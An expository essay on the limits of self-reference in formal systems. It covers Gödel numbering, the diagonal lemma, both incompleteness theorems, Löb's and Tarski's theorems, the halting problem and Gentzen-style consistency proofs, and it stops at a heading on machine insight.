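# The Limits of Self-Description and Self-Knowledge in Formal Systems, Human Minds and AI

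## Formal systems and how they can refer to themselves

Logicians, philosophers of mind and, more recently, AI researchers have studied what a system can express, prove or know about itself. Logicians gave the first exact answers in the 1930s. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system containing enough arithmetic cannot prove the standard statement of its own consistency, and Alfred Tarski proved that no such system can define truth for its own language. People have argued ever since about what these theorems mean for minds and computers. Some conclude that human minds can do more than any machine, some that minds and machines are equally unable to know themselves, and some that the theorems have no bearing on thinking.

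### Formal systems, syntax and semantics

A formal system consists of a language, a set of axioms and some rules of inference. A proof is a finite list of formulas in which every line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. The system is formal because a mechanical procedure can check whether a text is a proof. In a 1933 lecture quoted in *Gödel's Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)* (Sieg, 2020), Gödel said that the rules "refer only to the outward structure of the formulas, not to their meaning". A machine or a person who knew no mathematics could therefore apply them.

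The standard formal system for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its language has a symbol for zero and a mark ′ for "the next number after", so that 0′ is one and 0′′ is two. It also has +, ×, = and the logical signs ¬ (not), ∧ (and), → (if … then), ∀ (for all) and ∃ (there is). Four of its axioms are:

- ¬(0 = x′). Zero does not come next after any number.
- x′ = y′ → x = y. Different numbers have different successors.
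- x + 0 = x.
- x + y′ = (x + y)′.

Two more axioms govern multiplication in the same style. The rest are axioms of induction, one for each formula P(x): if P holds of 0, and if it holds of x′ whenever it holds of x, then it holds of every number. There are infinitely many of these axioms, but recognizing one is routine and mechanical, as Panu Raatikainen notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*.

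Here is a proof that one plus one is two. Substituting 0′ for x and 0 for y in the fourth axiom gives 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′. The third axiom gives 0′ + 0 = 0′. Replacing 0′ + 0 with 0′ in the first equation gives 0′ + 0′ = 0′′. Each step matches one pattern of symbols against another, which doesn't require knowing what "+" means.

In logic, syntax concerns which strings of symbols the system proves, and semantics concerns which sentences are true of the numbers. We can check whether a plain equation such as 5 + 7 = 2 × 6 is true by calculating both sides. A sentence that begins "for all x" is harder to check, because it is true only if each of its infinitely many instances is true, and, as David Hilbert remarked in 1928, "One cannot, after all, try out all numbers". Mathematicians usually rely on proof instead, which raises the question of how many of the true sentences can be proved.

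A system is *consistent* if it proves no sentence together with its negation, and *complete* if it proves or refutes every sentence of its language. Both are syntactic notions. A system is *sound* if it proves only true sentences, which is a semantic notion and a stronger one than consistency. For example, a system whose only axiom is 0 = 0′ is consistent, because the axiom is true in a world with a single object, but it is not sound, because the axiom is false of the numbers. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so it is trivially complete. Some consistent systems are also complete. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is one.

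### Hilbert's programme

The theorems of the 1930s addressed Hilbert's hope of defending mathematics that uses the infinite. Mathematicians around 1920 reasoned freely about infinite totalities, and critics such as L. E. J. Brouwer objected that they had no right to. Hilbert wanted to keep the mathematics and answer the objection. *Hilbert's Program and Infinity* (Zach, 2026) describes his strategy as first writing mathematics out in a formal system, then showing, by methods that avoid the infinite, that no derivation in the system ends in a contradiction. Hilbert called these methods "finitary". Roughly, they amount to inspecting, comparing and transforming finite strings of signs.

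This was a sensible thing to try, because a proof about infinite sets is itself a finite string, and a claim that no such string ends in ¬(0 = 0) is a claim about finite objects. The method works for a small enough system. Zach shows this for arithmetic without the signs ∀ and ∃. Calculation can confirm that each axiom of this system is true, and its one rule of inference derives only truths from truths. Every provable formula is therefore true, so the false formula ¬(0 = 0) has no proof.

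By 1928 Hilbert believed that his collaborators had done the same for the whole of number theory. In September 1930 Gödel announced his first incompleteness theorem at a conference in Königsberg. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program*, logicians have generally taken his results to show that nobody can carry out the programme, though a few still defend versions of it.

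### Gödel numbering

Hilbert's question concerned strings of symbols, while the sentences of PA concern numbers. Gödel joined the two by assigning a number to every string. Many schemes will do. The one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* starts by numbering the symbols, and treats ∧ and ∃ as abbreviations for combinations of the others:

| Symbol | 0 | ′ | + | × | = | ( | ) | → | ¬ | ∀ | x |
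|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |

To code a formula, take the prime numbers in order, raise each to the number of the symbol in that position, and multiply. The formula 0 = 0 has the symbol numbers 1, 5, 1, so its code is

2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2 × 243 × 5 = 2430.

Decoding works because every whole number greater than 1 factors into primes in exactly one way. For example, 18 is 2¹ × 3², and the exponents 1 and 2 are the symbol numbers for 0 and ′, so 18 decodes to the expression 0′. Writing the symbol numbers in a row would be ambiguous, since "11" could stand for two zeros or for the variable x.

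Facts about formulas now turn into facts about numbers. That the formula 0 = 0 begins with the symbol 0 comes to this: 2430 is divisible by 2 and not by 4. PA can express that directly:

∃x (x × 2 = 2430) ∧ ¬∃x (x × 4 = 2430),

where each figure abbreviates a 0 followed by that many marks. Quanta Magazine's *How Gödel's Proof Works* (2020) has a similar translation, for the statement that a formula begins with a negation sign.

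Proofs get numbers too. A proof is a list of formulas, so it can be coded in the same way, with the codes of its formulas as exponents. The formula 0 = 0 is an axiom of identity and therefore a one-line proof of itself, with the code 2²⁴³⁰, a number of 732 digits. Nobody computes with such numbers. The coding matters because it makes "x is the code of a proof of the formula with code y" a definite relation between numbers, which a machine could check for any given pair. Logicians write it Prf(x, y). PA can express every relation that a machine can check in this way, including Prf. For any two particular numbers, PA proves that Prf holds between them if it does and refutes it if it does not.

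The *provability predicate* Prov(y) abbreviates ∃x Prf(x, y), meaning "some number codes a proof of formula y". Write ⌜A⌝ for the code of a sentence A. If A has a proof, then PA proves Prov(⌜A⌝), because PA proves Prf(n, ⌜A⌝) for the number n that codes the proof. If A has no proof, PA may not prove ¬Prov(⌜A⌝), because checking the numbers one at a time never ends.

The consistency of a system F can also be expressed as a sentence of arithmetic, Con(F), which states that no number codes a proof in F of a contradiction. For PA, this sentence can be ¬Prov(⌜0 = 0′⌝). Hilbert's question about PA's consistency can therefore be expressed in the language of PA itself.

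### The diagonal lemma

English has the phrase "this sentence". PA has nothing like it, since its terms name only numbers. But a sentence can describe itself without the word "this". Take the phrase

> makes a sentence of twenty words after its own quotation

and put it after its own quotation:

> "makes a sentence of twenty words after its own quotation" makes a sentence of twenty words after its own quotation.

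The phrase has ten words and occurs twice, so the sentence is true. The sentence contains a quoted phrase and instructions for building something from it, and following those instructions produces the sentence itself.

Arithmetic uses code numbers instead of quotations, and substitution for a variable instead of writing one thing after another. For example, the formula x = x has the code 2¹¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹¹, which is 24,300,000,000,000. Substituting that number for x gives the sentence 24,300,000,000,000 = 24,300,000,000,000. Let diag(n) be the code of the sentence we get by taking the formula with code n and substituting n for its variable. Because diag can be computed mechanically, PA has a formula Diag(x, y) that expresses "y is diag(x)".

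**The diagonal lemma.** For every formula A(x) with one free variable there is a sentence D such that PA proves D ↔ A(⌜D⌝), where ↔ means "if and only if".

*Proof.* Let B(x) be the formula ∃y (Diag(x, y) ∧ A(y)), or in words, "diag(x) has the property A". This formula has a code. Call it k, and let D be the sentence B(k). By the definition of diag, diag(k) is the code of B(k), which is to say ⌜D⌝. PA can verify this one calculation, and can also prove that diag(k) has no other value. So PA proves that "diag(k) has the property A", which is D, holds if and only if A(⌜D⌝) does. ∎

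In the English example, "makes a sentence of twenty words" corresponds to A, the ten-word phrase to B(x), and the full sentence to D. The construction is not circular because, as *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness* (2026) points out, the formula is complete before anyone substitutes its code into it. In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, Saitou and Noguchi (2026) formalized the construction and both of Gödel's theorems in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step for errors.

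People still find the proof of the diagonal lemma strange. Serény, in *The diagonal lemma as the formalized Grelling paradox*, quotes another author who knew nobody with "a fully satisfying understanding" of why it works. Serény explains the proof as a translation of an old puzzle about adjectives. Some adjectives describe themselves ("short" is a short word) and some do not ("long" is not a long one). Those that do not are called "heterological", and the puzzle is whether "heterological" is itself heterological. Either answer leads to a contradiction. Applying an adjective to itself corresponds to substituting a formula's own code for its variable, but the formal version produces a theorem instead of a contradiction.

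The lemma holds for any property A that arithmetic can express. Taking A to be "is not provable" gives the Gödel sentence, from which the incompleteness theorems follow. A closely related method produces computer programs that contain their own code.

Raatikainen warns against relying on the usual popular description of D as a sentence that "says of itself" that it has the property A. The lemma supplies only a provable equivalence, which guarantees that D and A(⌜D⌝) have the same truth value but not that they have the same meaning. For example, PA proves that 0 = 0 if and only if 0′ + 0′ = 0′′, simply because it proves both, but the two sentences make different claims. A sentence can even satisfy the lemma without being about itself in any sense. If A(x) is x = x, then 0 = 0 can serve as D, since PA proves that 0 = 0 if and only if 2430 = 2430, where 2430 is the code of 0 = 0. The particular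 D built in the proof has a better claim to self-reference, because it contains a description that picks out its own code. But the first incompleteness theorem needs only the equivalence, so an argument that relies on a system "talking about itself" in some richer sense needs separate support.

### Turing machines

Gödel's 1931 paper dealt with one large system and its extensions. He needed an exact account of "mechanical procedure" to cover every formal system, and in notes added in the 1960s he credited Alan Turing with providing one. A Turing machine is a finite table of instructions that acts on a tape of squares. At each step the machine reads the symbol on one square. That symbol and the machine's current state, one of finitely many, determine which symbol it writes, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next.

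Turing reached this design in 1936 by thinking about a person calculating by rote. In Sieg's reconstruction of the argument, such a person can take in only a limited number of different arrangements of symbols at a glance, and can change only what they have taken in. A Turing machine can do any work broken into steps that small. The claim that these machines capture every mechanical procedure is the Church–Turing thesis. It links an informal idea to an exact one, so it is not a theorem in the ordinary sense, but the rival definitions of the period all turned out to cover the same procedures. Turing's analysis covers people following rules, and leaves open whether other kinds of thinking are mechanical.

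Formal systems and machines that print sentences can be treated as interchangeable here. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives an easy way to turn a system into a machine. The machine goes through all strings of symbols in order of length, checks whether each one is a proof, and if so prints the sentence it proves. Every theorem is eventually printed. But a sentence that has not been printed yet may still be printed later, so the machine does not necessarily give us a way to decide whether a given sentence is a theorem.

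Turning a machine back into a formal system takes a variant of a trick devised by the logician William Craig. Suppose a machine prints the sentences A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on. We can't simply use these as axioms, because checking whether a sentence is on the list might take forever. Instead, for each n, we use the axiom "Aₙ ∧ n = n". The added clause is trivially true, so it doesn't change what follows from the axiom, but it records the sentence's position in the list. We can then check a supposed axiom by reading off n, running the machine until it has printed n sentences, and comparing the last one with the first part of the axiom. The result is a proper formal system whose theorems are exactly the logical consequences of what the machine prints.

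This match makes results about proof relevant to debates about minds and computers. Suppose a machine could print exactly the arithmetical statements that an ideal mathematician can prove. If those statements include all their own logical consequences, they are the theorems of some formal system, and Gödel's results apply to that system provided it is consistent and contains enough arithmetic. But the match is between systems and lists of sentences, so we first have to decide which of a machine's outputs count as its theorems. This is trivial for a program written to print proofs, but not for a brain or a chatbot, which also guesses, jokes and makes mistakes.

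## What Gödel, Tarski and Löb proved

Gödel applied the diagonal lemma to unprovability, Tarski to untruth, and Martin Löb to a conditional about provability. In the proofs below, F is PA or any formal system that proves everything PA proves.

### The first incompleteness theorem

Gödel (1931), in *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica And Related Systems*, showed that even elementary arithmetic contains sentences that the system can neither prove nor refute. To find one, apply the diagonal lemma to the formula ¬Prov(x). The result is the Gödel sentence of F, a sentence G such that

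F proves G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝).

**The first incompleteness theorem.** If F is consistent, F does not prove G. If F is also ω-consistent, F does not prove ¬G.

*Proof of the first half.* Suppose F proves G, and let n be the code of the proof. F can check this proof, so it proves Prf(n, ⌜G⌝) and therefore Prov(⌜G⌝). But F also proves ¬Prov(⌜G⌝) from G and the equivalence above, so F is inconsistent.

*Proof of the second half.* Suppose F proves ¬G. By the equivalence, F proves Prov(⌜G⌝), which is short for ∃x Prf(x, ⌜G⌝). If F is consistent, G has no proof, so 0 does not code a proof of G, nor does 1, nor does 2, and F can verify each of these facts. F therefore proves that some number codes a proof of G, and also proves ¬Prf(0, ⌜G⌝), ¬Prf(1, ⌜G⌝), ¬Prf(2, ⌜G⌝) and so on without end. Gödel called a system that does this for some formula ω-inconsistent. The theorem assumes that F is not like this.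 ∎

An ω-inconsistent system can be consistent. A proof is finite, so it can use only finitely many of the sentences ¬Prf(n, ⌜G⌝), and no finite set of them contradicts the claim that some number codes a proof of G. But at least one theorem of an ω-inconsistent system must be false of the ordinary numbers, so every sound system is ω-consistent.

If F is consistent, G is true, because PA proves that G is equivalent to "no number codes a proof of G in F", and the first half of the proof showed that no number does. G is also a statement about ordinary whole numbers, although a very long one. According to the textbook chapter *Incompleteness*, G is equivalent to the claim that a certain polynomial equation has no solution in the natural numbers. Nobody would have had a reason to study that equation before Gödel.

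The incompleteness of F is unusual because adding the missing sentence G as an axiom does not remove it. Deleting an axiom can also make a complete system incomplete, but restoring that axiom makes the system complete again. If we add G to F, we get a new formal system with its own provability predicate and Gödel sentence, so the theorem applies again. The same happens if we add infinitely many axioms, as long as a machine can still recognize them.

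In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a different sentence for which consistency is enough in both halves. His sentence R satisfies

F proves R ↔ ∀y (Prf(y, ⌜R⌝) → ∃z (z < y ∧ Prf(z, ⌜¬R⌝))).

In words, for every proof of R there is a proof of ¬R with a smaller code.

Suppose F is consistent and proves R, with a proof coded by p. Then F proves that some number below p codes a proof of ¬R. Because F is consistent, no number below p does, and F can prove this case by case, since there are only finitely many such numbers. So F proves a contradiction, contrary to the assumption that it is consistent.

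Suppose F is consistent and proves ¬R, with a proof coded by q. Take any number y. If y is at most q, it does not code a proof of R, and F can again check these cases one at a time. If y is greater than q, then q is a smaller number that codes a proof of ¬R. The condition on y holds in both cases, so F also proves R, which contradicts its consistency. Gödel's proof had infinitely many cases to check and no way to finish, but Rosser's sentence lets F handle all the numbers above q in a single step.

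### The second incompleteness theorem

John von Neumann was in the audience in Königsberg when Gödel announced the first theorem. On 20 November 1930 he wrote to Gödel about a "remarkable" corollary, that such a system cannot prove its own consistency. Gödel had found it too. The idea is that the first half of the proof above is elementary reasoning about numbers and finite strings, so F should be able to carry it out. F would then prove "if F is consistent, G has no proof in F", and "G has no proof in F" is equivalent to G. If F also proved Con(F), it would prove G, which a consistent F cannot do.

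Logicians make this exact with three facts about the provability predicate, called the derivability conditions. Below, □A stands for Prov(⌜A⌝), and ⊥ stands for the false sentence 0 = 0′.

- **D1.** If F proves A, then F proves □A.
- **D2.** F proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- **D3.** F proves □A → □□A.

We have already used D1, which holds because F can check any given proof. D2 holds because we can join a proof of A → B to a proof of A, add the line B, and get a proof of B. This argument is easy to formalize in PA. D3 is D1 turned into a theorem of F, and proving it means carrying out the argument for D1 inside arithmetic. This takes about a dozen tedious pages, according to *The Unprovability of Consistency*, the next chapter of the same textbook. Gödel only sketched the proof of the second theorem. The first detailed proof appeared in 1939 in a book by Hilbert and Paul Bernays, and Löb put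 the conditions in their present form in 1955.

**The second incompleteness theorem.** If F is consistent, F does not prove Con(F), which is the sentence ¬□⊥.

*Proof.* F proves each of the following.

1. G → (□G → ⊥). This is one direction of the equivalence that defines G, since ¬□G and □G → ⊥ amount to the same thing.
2. □(G → (□G → ⊥)), from line 1 by D1.
3. □G → (□□G → □⊥), from line 2 by D2, used twice.
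4. □G → □□G, by D3.
5. □G → □⊥, from lines 3 and 4.
6. ¬□⊥ → ¬□G, which is line 5 reversed.
7. Con(F) → G, from line 6 and the equivalence.

If F proved Con(F), it would prove G by line 7. By the first theorem, F would then be inconsistent. ∎

The converse of line 7 is easier to prove. A contradiction implies everything, so F proves ⊥ → G, and D1 and D2 give □⊥ → □G. Since □G is equivalent to ¬G, F proves that if it is inconsistent then G is false. Together with line 7, this means F proves G ↔ Con(F), so the artificial-looking Gödel sentence is equivalent to the sentence that Hilbert wanted to prove.

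The second theorem, unlike the first, depends on how we write the provability predicate. Suppose we count a proof only if no proof of the opposite sentence has a smaller code, as in Rosser's argument. This excludes no proofs if the system is consistent, but the resulting predicate violates the derivability conditions, and PA proves the "consistency" sentence built from it. The conditions also don't define provability, since other formulas can satisfy all three. An example from the same textbook is the formula for "x is the code of a sentence".

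A proof of Con(F) in F would be no evidence that F is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves every sentence, including Con(F). The theorem that F cannot prove Con(F) matters because of what it implies about weaker systems. Mathematicians can formalize nearly all of their work in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice, or ZFC. If ZFC cannot prove its own consistency, no part of ZFC can prove it either, and Hilbert had wanted a consistency proof that used only a very small part.

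### A consistent theory that proves its own inconsistency

If PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA), so we can add ¬Con(PA) to it as an axiom without causing a contradiction. If the addition did cause one, PA would prove Con(PA) by contradiction. One axiom of the new system, PA*, is that some number codes a proof of 0 = 0′ from the axioms of PA. Every proof from the axioms of PA is also a proof from those of PA*, so PA*, though consistent, proves ¬Con(PA*), the standard sentence expressing its own inconsistency.

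Gödel's completeness theorem of 1929 helps explain how this is possible. By that theorem, every consistent system of this kind has a model, which is a collection of objects, with meanings for 0, ′, + and ×, in which all the axioms are true. A model of PA* must contain an object c for which Prf(c, ⌜0 = 0′⌝) is true. This c is not an ordinary number, because PA proves ¬Prf(n, ⌜0 = 0′⌝) for each ordinary number n. PA also proves, for each n, that anything other than 0, 1, …, n is greater than n, so c is greater than every ordinary number. Going down from c one predecessor at a time never reaches 0. Logicians call a model with such extra elements non-standard. Although c satisfies the formula Prf, no finite list of formulas corresponds to it, so nobody could write out the "proof" that it codes.

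The axioms of PA describe the ordinary numbers, but they also describe structures like this one, because nothing in them excludes the extra elements. The theorems of PA are true in all of these structures. G is true in some and false in others, which is why PA can neither prove nor refute it.

PA* also shows that Gödel needed his extra assumption. PA* proves ¬Con(PA*), which is equivalent to the negation of its own Gödel sentence. So a consistent system can refute its Gödel sentence, and consistency alone is not enough to prove the second half of the first theorem for G. But PA* can neither prove nor refute its own version of Rosser's sentence R.

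### Löb's theorem

Applying the diagonal lemma to Prov(x) itself gives a sentence H for which F proves H ↔ □H. H is equivalent to its own provability, whereas G is equivalent to its own unprovability. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether F proves H. Apparently, H could be either true and provable or false and unprovable without contradiction. Löb showed in 1955 that F proves H, and his proof gave a more general result.

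The general result concerns reflection principles, sentences of the form □A → A ("if A is provable, then A"). If F is sound, every such sentence is true, so we might expect F to prove them all.

**Löb's theorem.** If F proves □A → A, then F proves A.

Conversely, if F proves A, then it proves □A → A, because anything implies a theorem. So F proves the reflection principle □A → A for exactly those sentences A that it already proves, and these principles add no new theorems. For example, if PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA), so it does not prove "if Con(PA) is provable in PA, then Con(PA)" either.

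Löb's proof follows a puzzle called Curry's paradox. Consider the sentence "If this sentence is true, then 2 + 2 = 5". Suppose it is true. Then its condition is met, so 2 + 2 = 5. We have shown that if the sentence is true, then 2 + 2 = 5. But that is the sentence itself, so it is true, and 2 + 2 = 5. Löb's proof uses the same steps with "provable" in place of "true".

*Proof.* Suppose F proves □A → A. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence S such that F proves S ↔ (□S → A). F then proves each of the following.

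1. S → (□S → A), from the equivalence.
2. □S → (□□S → □A), from line 1 by D1 and D2.
3. □S → □□S, by D3.
4. □S → □A, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □S → A, from line 4 and the assumption □A → A.
6. S, from line 5 and the equivalence.
7. □S, from line 6 by D1.
8. A, from lines 5 and 7. ∎

Henkin's question now has an answer. F proves □H → H by the definition of H, so it proves H.

The second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where A is ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which is Con(F), so if F proves Con(F), it proves ⊥. The proofs of the two theorems are also nearly the same. *Theory Loeb*, a computer-checked version in the Archive of Formal Proofs, derives the proof of Löb's theorem from those of Gödel's theorems by replacing negation with "implies φ" throughout.

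Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's second theorem. Suppose F does not prove A. Then F plus ¬A is consistent, so by the second theorem it does not prove its own consistency. F plus ¬A is consistent exactly when F does not prove A, which is written ¬□A, so F plus ¬A does not prove ¬□A. Therefore F does not prove ¬A → ¬□A, or its contrapositive, □A → A.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Löb credited the general theorem to his paper's anonymous referee, who turned out to be Henkin.

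### Tarski's theorem

A truth predicate would satisfy the principle that a provability predicate cannot. "'Snow is white' is true" is equivalent to "snow is white", and the same goes for any other sentence. Tarski took this as the test for a definition of truth. A formula T(x) is a truth predicate for F if F proves

T(⌜A⌝) ↔ A

for every sentence A of its language.

**Tarski's theorem.** If F is consistent, no formula in its language is a truth predicate for F.

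*Proof.* Suppose T(x) is one. Apply the diagonal lemma to ¬T(x) to get a sentence L for which F proves L ↔ ¬T(⌜L⌝). This is a formal version of the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true". Since T is a truth predicate, F also proves T(⌜L⌝) ↔ L. Putting the two together, F proves L ↔ ¬L, which is a contradiction. ∎

The same argument works for truth instead of proof. Suppose some formula T(x) of arithmetic held of exactly the codes of the true sentences of arithmetic. Then there would be a sentence L that is true if and only if T does not hold of L's code, so L would be true if and only if it was not true. This is a contradiction, so no such formula exists.

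The liar sentence is built in almost the same way as the Gödel sentence, but it uses a truth formula T(x) in place of Prov(x). Prov(x) exists in arithmetic, so G exists too, and F neither proves nor refutes it. The contradiction from the liar sentence shows that T(x) does not exist. Arithmetic can therefore describe its own formulas and proofs, but not which of its own sentences are true. Defining truth for a language requires a richer language, called the metalanguage.

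Gödel found this result before Tarski did. In 1930 he was trying to help Hilbert's programme by using arithmetic to prove the consistency of second-order arithmetic, a stronger system that also deals with sets of numbers. He needed a definition of arithmetical truth, but he ran into the liar paradox and concluded that arithmetic could not supply one. Incompleteness follows quickly, because arithmetic can define the set of provable sentences but not the set of true ones, so the two sets are different. If every provable sentence is true, some true sentence must be unprovable. This argument does not produce an example, and it relies on the idea of truth, which many philosophers in Gödel's Vienna distrusted. Gödel then worked out the version he published, which uses consistency and ω-consistency instead. *Tarski's Undefinability Theorem and Diagonal Lemma* (Salehi, 2020) also avoids the idea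 of truth, deriving Rosser's form of the first incompleteness theorem from a purely syntactic version of Tarski's theorem.

The argument from truth also applies to some theories that Gödel's published theorem does not cover, because it requires only that arithmetic can define the set of provable sentences, not that a machine can check proofs. Any sound theory of arithmetic whose set of theorems is definable by a formula of arithmetic is therefore incomplete, even if no machine could list those theorems.

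### The halting problem

In 1936, Turing applied the same kind of argument to programs. In modern terms, he proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever.

*Proof.* Suppose there is a program `halts(p, x)` that always finishes, and that returns "yes" if the program with code p finishes on input x and "no" if it does not. We can use it to write another program, D, which takes an input p and runs `halts(p, p)`. D then loops forever if the result is "yes" and stops if it is "no".

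Let d be the code of D, and give D the input d. If D finishes on this input, `halts(d, d)` answers "yes", so D loops forever. If D does not finish, `halts(d, d)` answers "no", so D stops. Both cases are contradictory, so there is no such program as `halts`. ∎

Running a program on its own code corresponds to substituting a formula's own code for its variable, and doing the opposite of what `halts` predicts corresponds to the negation sign in G and L. Rice's theorem of 1953 generalizes the result to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No program can decide in every case whether a given program has such a property.

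The undecidability of the halting problem also proves incompleteness. Arithmetic can express "program p finishes on input x". If F were sound and complete, we could decide whether p finishes on x by searching through the proofs in F until we found a proof of that sentence or of its negation. We would always find one because F is complete, and the sentence it proved would be true because F is sound. This search would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so no sound F is complete.

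This search works for any complete formal system, so every such system is decidable, meaning that a mechanical procedure can determine whether any given sentence is a theorem. Arithmetic is not decidable, and neither is pure logic. Even Robinson arithmetic, or Q, a weak theory with only seven axioms and no induction, is undecidable. A sentence B is a theorem of Q exactly when "if the seven axioms hold, then B" is a truth of pure logic. A procedure for recognizing all truths of pure logic would therefore decide Q. Hilbert had asked for such a procedure, and Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that none exists.

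### Proofs that arithmetic is consistent

Gödel's first theorem is always about one system at a time, so it does not show that there are truths nobody can prove, as people often think. Any sentence that F does not prove is provable in some other system, if only because that system has it as an axiom. Such a proof is trivial, but Con(PA), the most famous example, has better ones.

The simplest proof that PA is consistent uses ZFC. As Chow (2018) explains in *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, the proof exhibits something that satisfies all the axioms of PA, namely the set of natural numbers. The rules of inference lead only from truths to truths, so every theorem of PA is also true of the natural numbers. The sentence 0 = 0′ is false, so it is not a theorem. The same argument worked for the small system without ∀ and ∃, where we could confirm each truth by calculation. PA cannot carry out the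 argument, because the argument uses the notion of truth for arbitrary arithmetical sentences, and by Tarski's theorem no formula of PA defines that notion. Set theory can define it, and Chow notes that axioms much weaker than ZFC would be enough.

Some mathematicians have remained unconvinced that PA is consistent. Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist, said in a 2010 lecture that he seriously suspected it might be inconsistent. About a year later Edward Nelson of Princeton announced a proof that PA was inconsistent, but Daniel Tausk and Terence Tao independently found a fatal error and Nelson withdrew the claim. The set-theoretic proof of consistency assumes that every sentence of arithmetic is either true or false of the infinite collection of numbers, however many times "for all" and "there exists" alternate in it, and a sceptic about PA may doubt that assumption.

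In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen gave a proof that avoids the assumption. It uses ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity. A theorem that Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 illustrates how they work. We start with a whole number and write it in powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way. We replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. Then we write the result in powers of 3, replace every 3 with a 4, and subtract 1 again, and so on. Starting from 3, we get 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, we get 4, 26, 41, 60, 83 and then much larger numbers. Goodstein proved that every such sequence eventually reaches 0. The number of steps this takes from 4 has more than 100 million digits.

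To see why, replace the base at each stage with the symbol ω, which stands for the first ordinal after all the ordinary numbers:

| Number | In powers of the base | With ω for the base |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 26 | 2 × 3² + 2 × 3 + 2 | ω² × 2 + ω × 2 + 2 |
| 41 | 2 × 4² + 2 × 4 + 1 | ω² × 2 + ω × 2 + 1 |
| 60 | 2 × 5² + 2 × 5 | ω² × 2 + ω × 2 |
| 83 | 2 × 6² + 6 + 5 | ω² × 2 + ω + 5 |

The numbers in the first column grow, but the ordinals in the last column decrease at every step. A sequence of ordinals cannot decrease forever. The first step down from ω leads to some ordinary number n, and then at most n steps remain. The first step down from ω × 2 leads to some ω + n at most, and after at most n more steps the sequence is at ω or below. Similar reasoning covers every ordinal that can be written with ω, addition and powers. The first ordinal beyond all of these is called ε₀.

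Gentzen applied the same idea to proofs. According to *Goodstein revisited* (2014), he assigned an ordinal below ε₀ to every derivation in PA and gave a procedure that turns any derivation of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. If PA were inconsistent, repeating this procedure would produce an endless descending sequence of ordinals below ε₀. No such sequence exists, so PA is consistent.

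Everything in this proof except the claim about descending sequences can be carried out in primitive recursive arithmetic, a weak system that allows induction only for formulas without ∀ and ∃ and that logicians widely accept as finitary. By the second incompleteness theorem, PA therefore cannot prove the claim about descending sequences. According to *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* (2024), PA proves the corresponding principle of induction up to each particular ordinal below ε₀, but not up to ε₀ itself. Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove Goodstein's theorem either.

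A consistency proof for PA need not assume something stronger than PA, so Chow rejects the charge that such a proof must be circular. The second theorem rules out a proof in PA or in any part of it, but Gentzen's assumptions are neither a part of PA nor an extension of it. They include one principle that PA does not prove, but leave out PA's induction for formulas of any complexity. Voevodsky objected that this principle rests only on a claim that it is self-evident. Chow answers that Gentzen argued for it, using an induction that is quite ordinary by mathematical standards. Whether that argument is finitary is open to dispute, since the word has no exact definition. Every proof needs assumptions, and someone who rejects this one will have to give up a good deal of other mathematics.

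The incompleteness theorems leave open whether every arithmetical truth has a proof that people could come to accept. Even ZFC has a Gödel sentence, and proving it requires axioms beyond those that mathematicians ordinarily use.

### Which systems the theorems cover

Rosser's version of the first theorem applies to any consistent formal system that contains a certain amount of arithmetic. The seven axioms of Q are enough. The usual proofs of the second theorem need somewhat more, roughly primitive recursive arithmetic, because Q is too weak to prove facts such as D2. Systems about things other than numbers can also qualify. ZFC is about sets, but we can translate the language of arithmetic into its language so that the axioms of arithmetic become theorems of ZFC.

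If any of the three conditions fails, a system can be complete:

| System | Consistent | Formal | Enough arithmetic | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA | yes | yes | yes | no |
| PA with 0 = 0′ as an extra axiom | no | yes | yes | yes |
| All true sentences of arithmetic, taken as axioms | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Arithmetic with addition only | yes | yes | no | yes |
| The elementary theory of the real numbers | yes | yes | no | yes |

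Popular accounts tend to leave out the third condition. Wolchover (2026), in *What Do Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*, writes that "no formal system of mathematics" can ever be complete, but Presburger's arithmetic is both complete and decidable. It lacks multiplication, so its formulas cannot define the relation Prf, which Gödel's construction requires. Thoralf Skolem showed in 1930 that the theory of multiplication without addition is also complete.

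The theory of the real numbers is a more surprising case, because it has both addition and multiplication. Tarski showed in a work published in 1948 that it is complete and decidable. His procedure turns a formula that begins with "there exists" into an equivalent one that does not. For example, "there is a real number x such that x² + bx + c = 0" is equivalent to b² − 4c ≥ 0. Repeating this step reduces every sentence to a calculation with particular numbers, which a machine can carry out. Elementary Euclidean geometry is decidable too, since coordinates turn statements about points into statements about real numbers.

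This theory does not contain arithmetic, even though the natural numbers are among the real numbers, because it has no formula that picks out the natural numbers from the rest. Tarski's procedure turns every formula about a single real number x into an equivalent one built from polynomial equations and inequalities. The numbers that satisfy such a formula form a finite collection of separate points and unbroken intervals, so they cannot be exactly the natural numbers, which are infinitely many separate points.

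## The view that no machine can match mathematical insight

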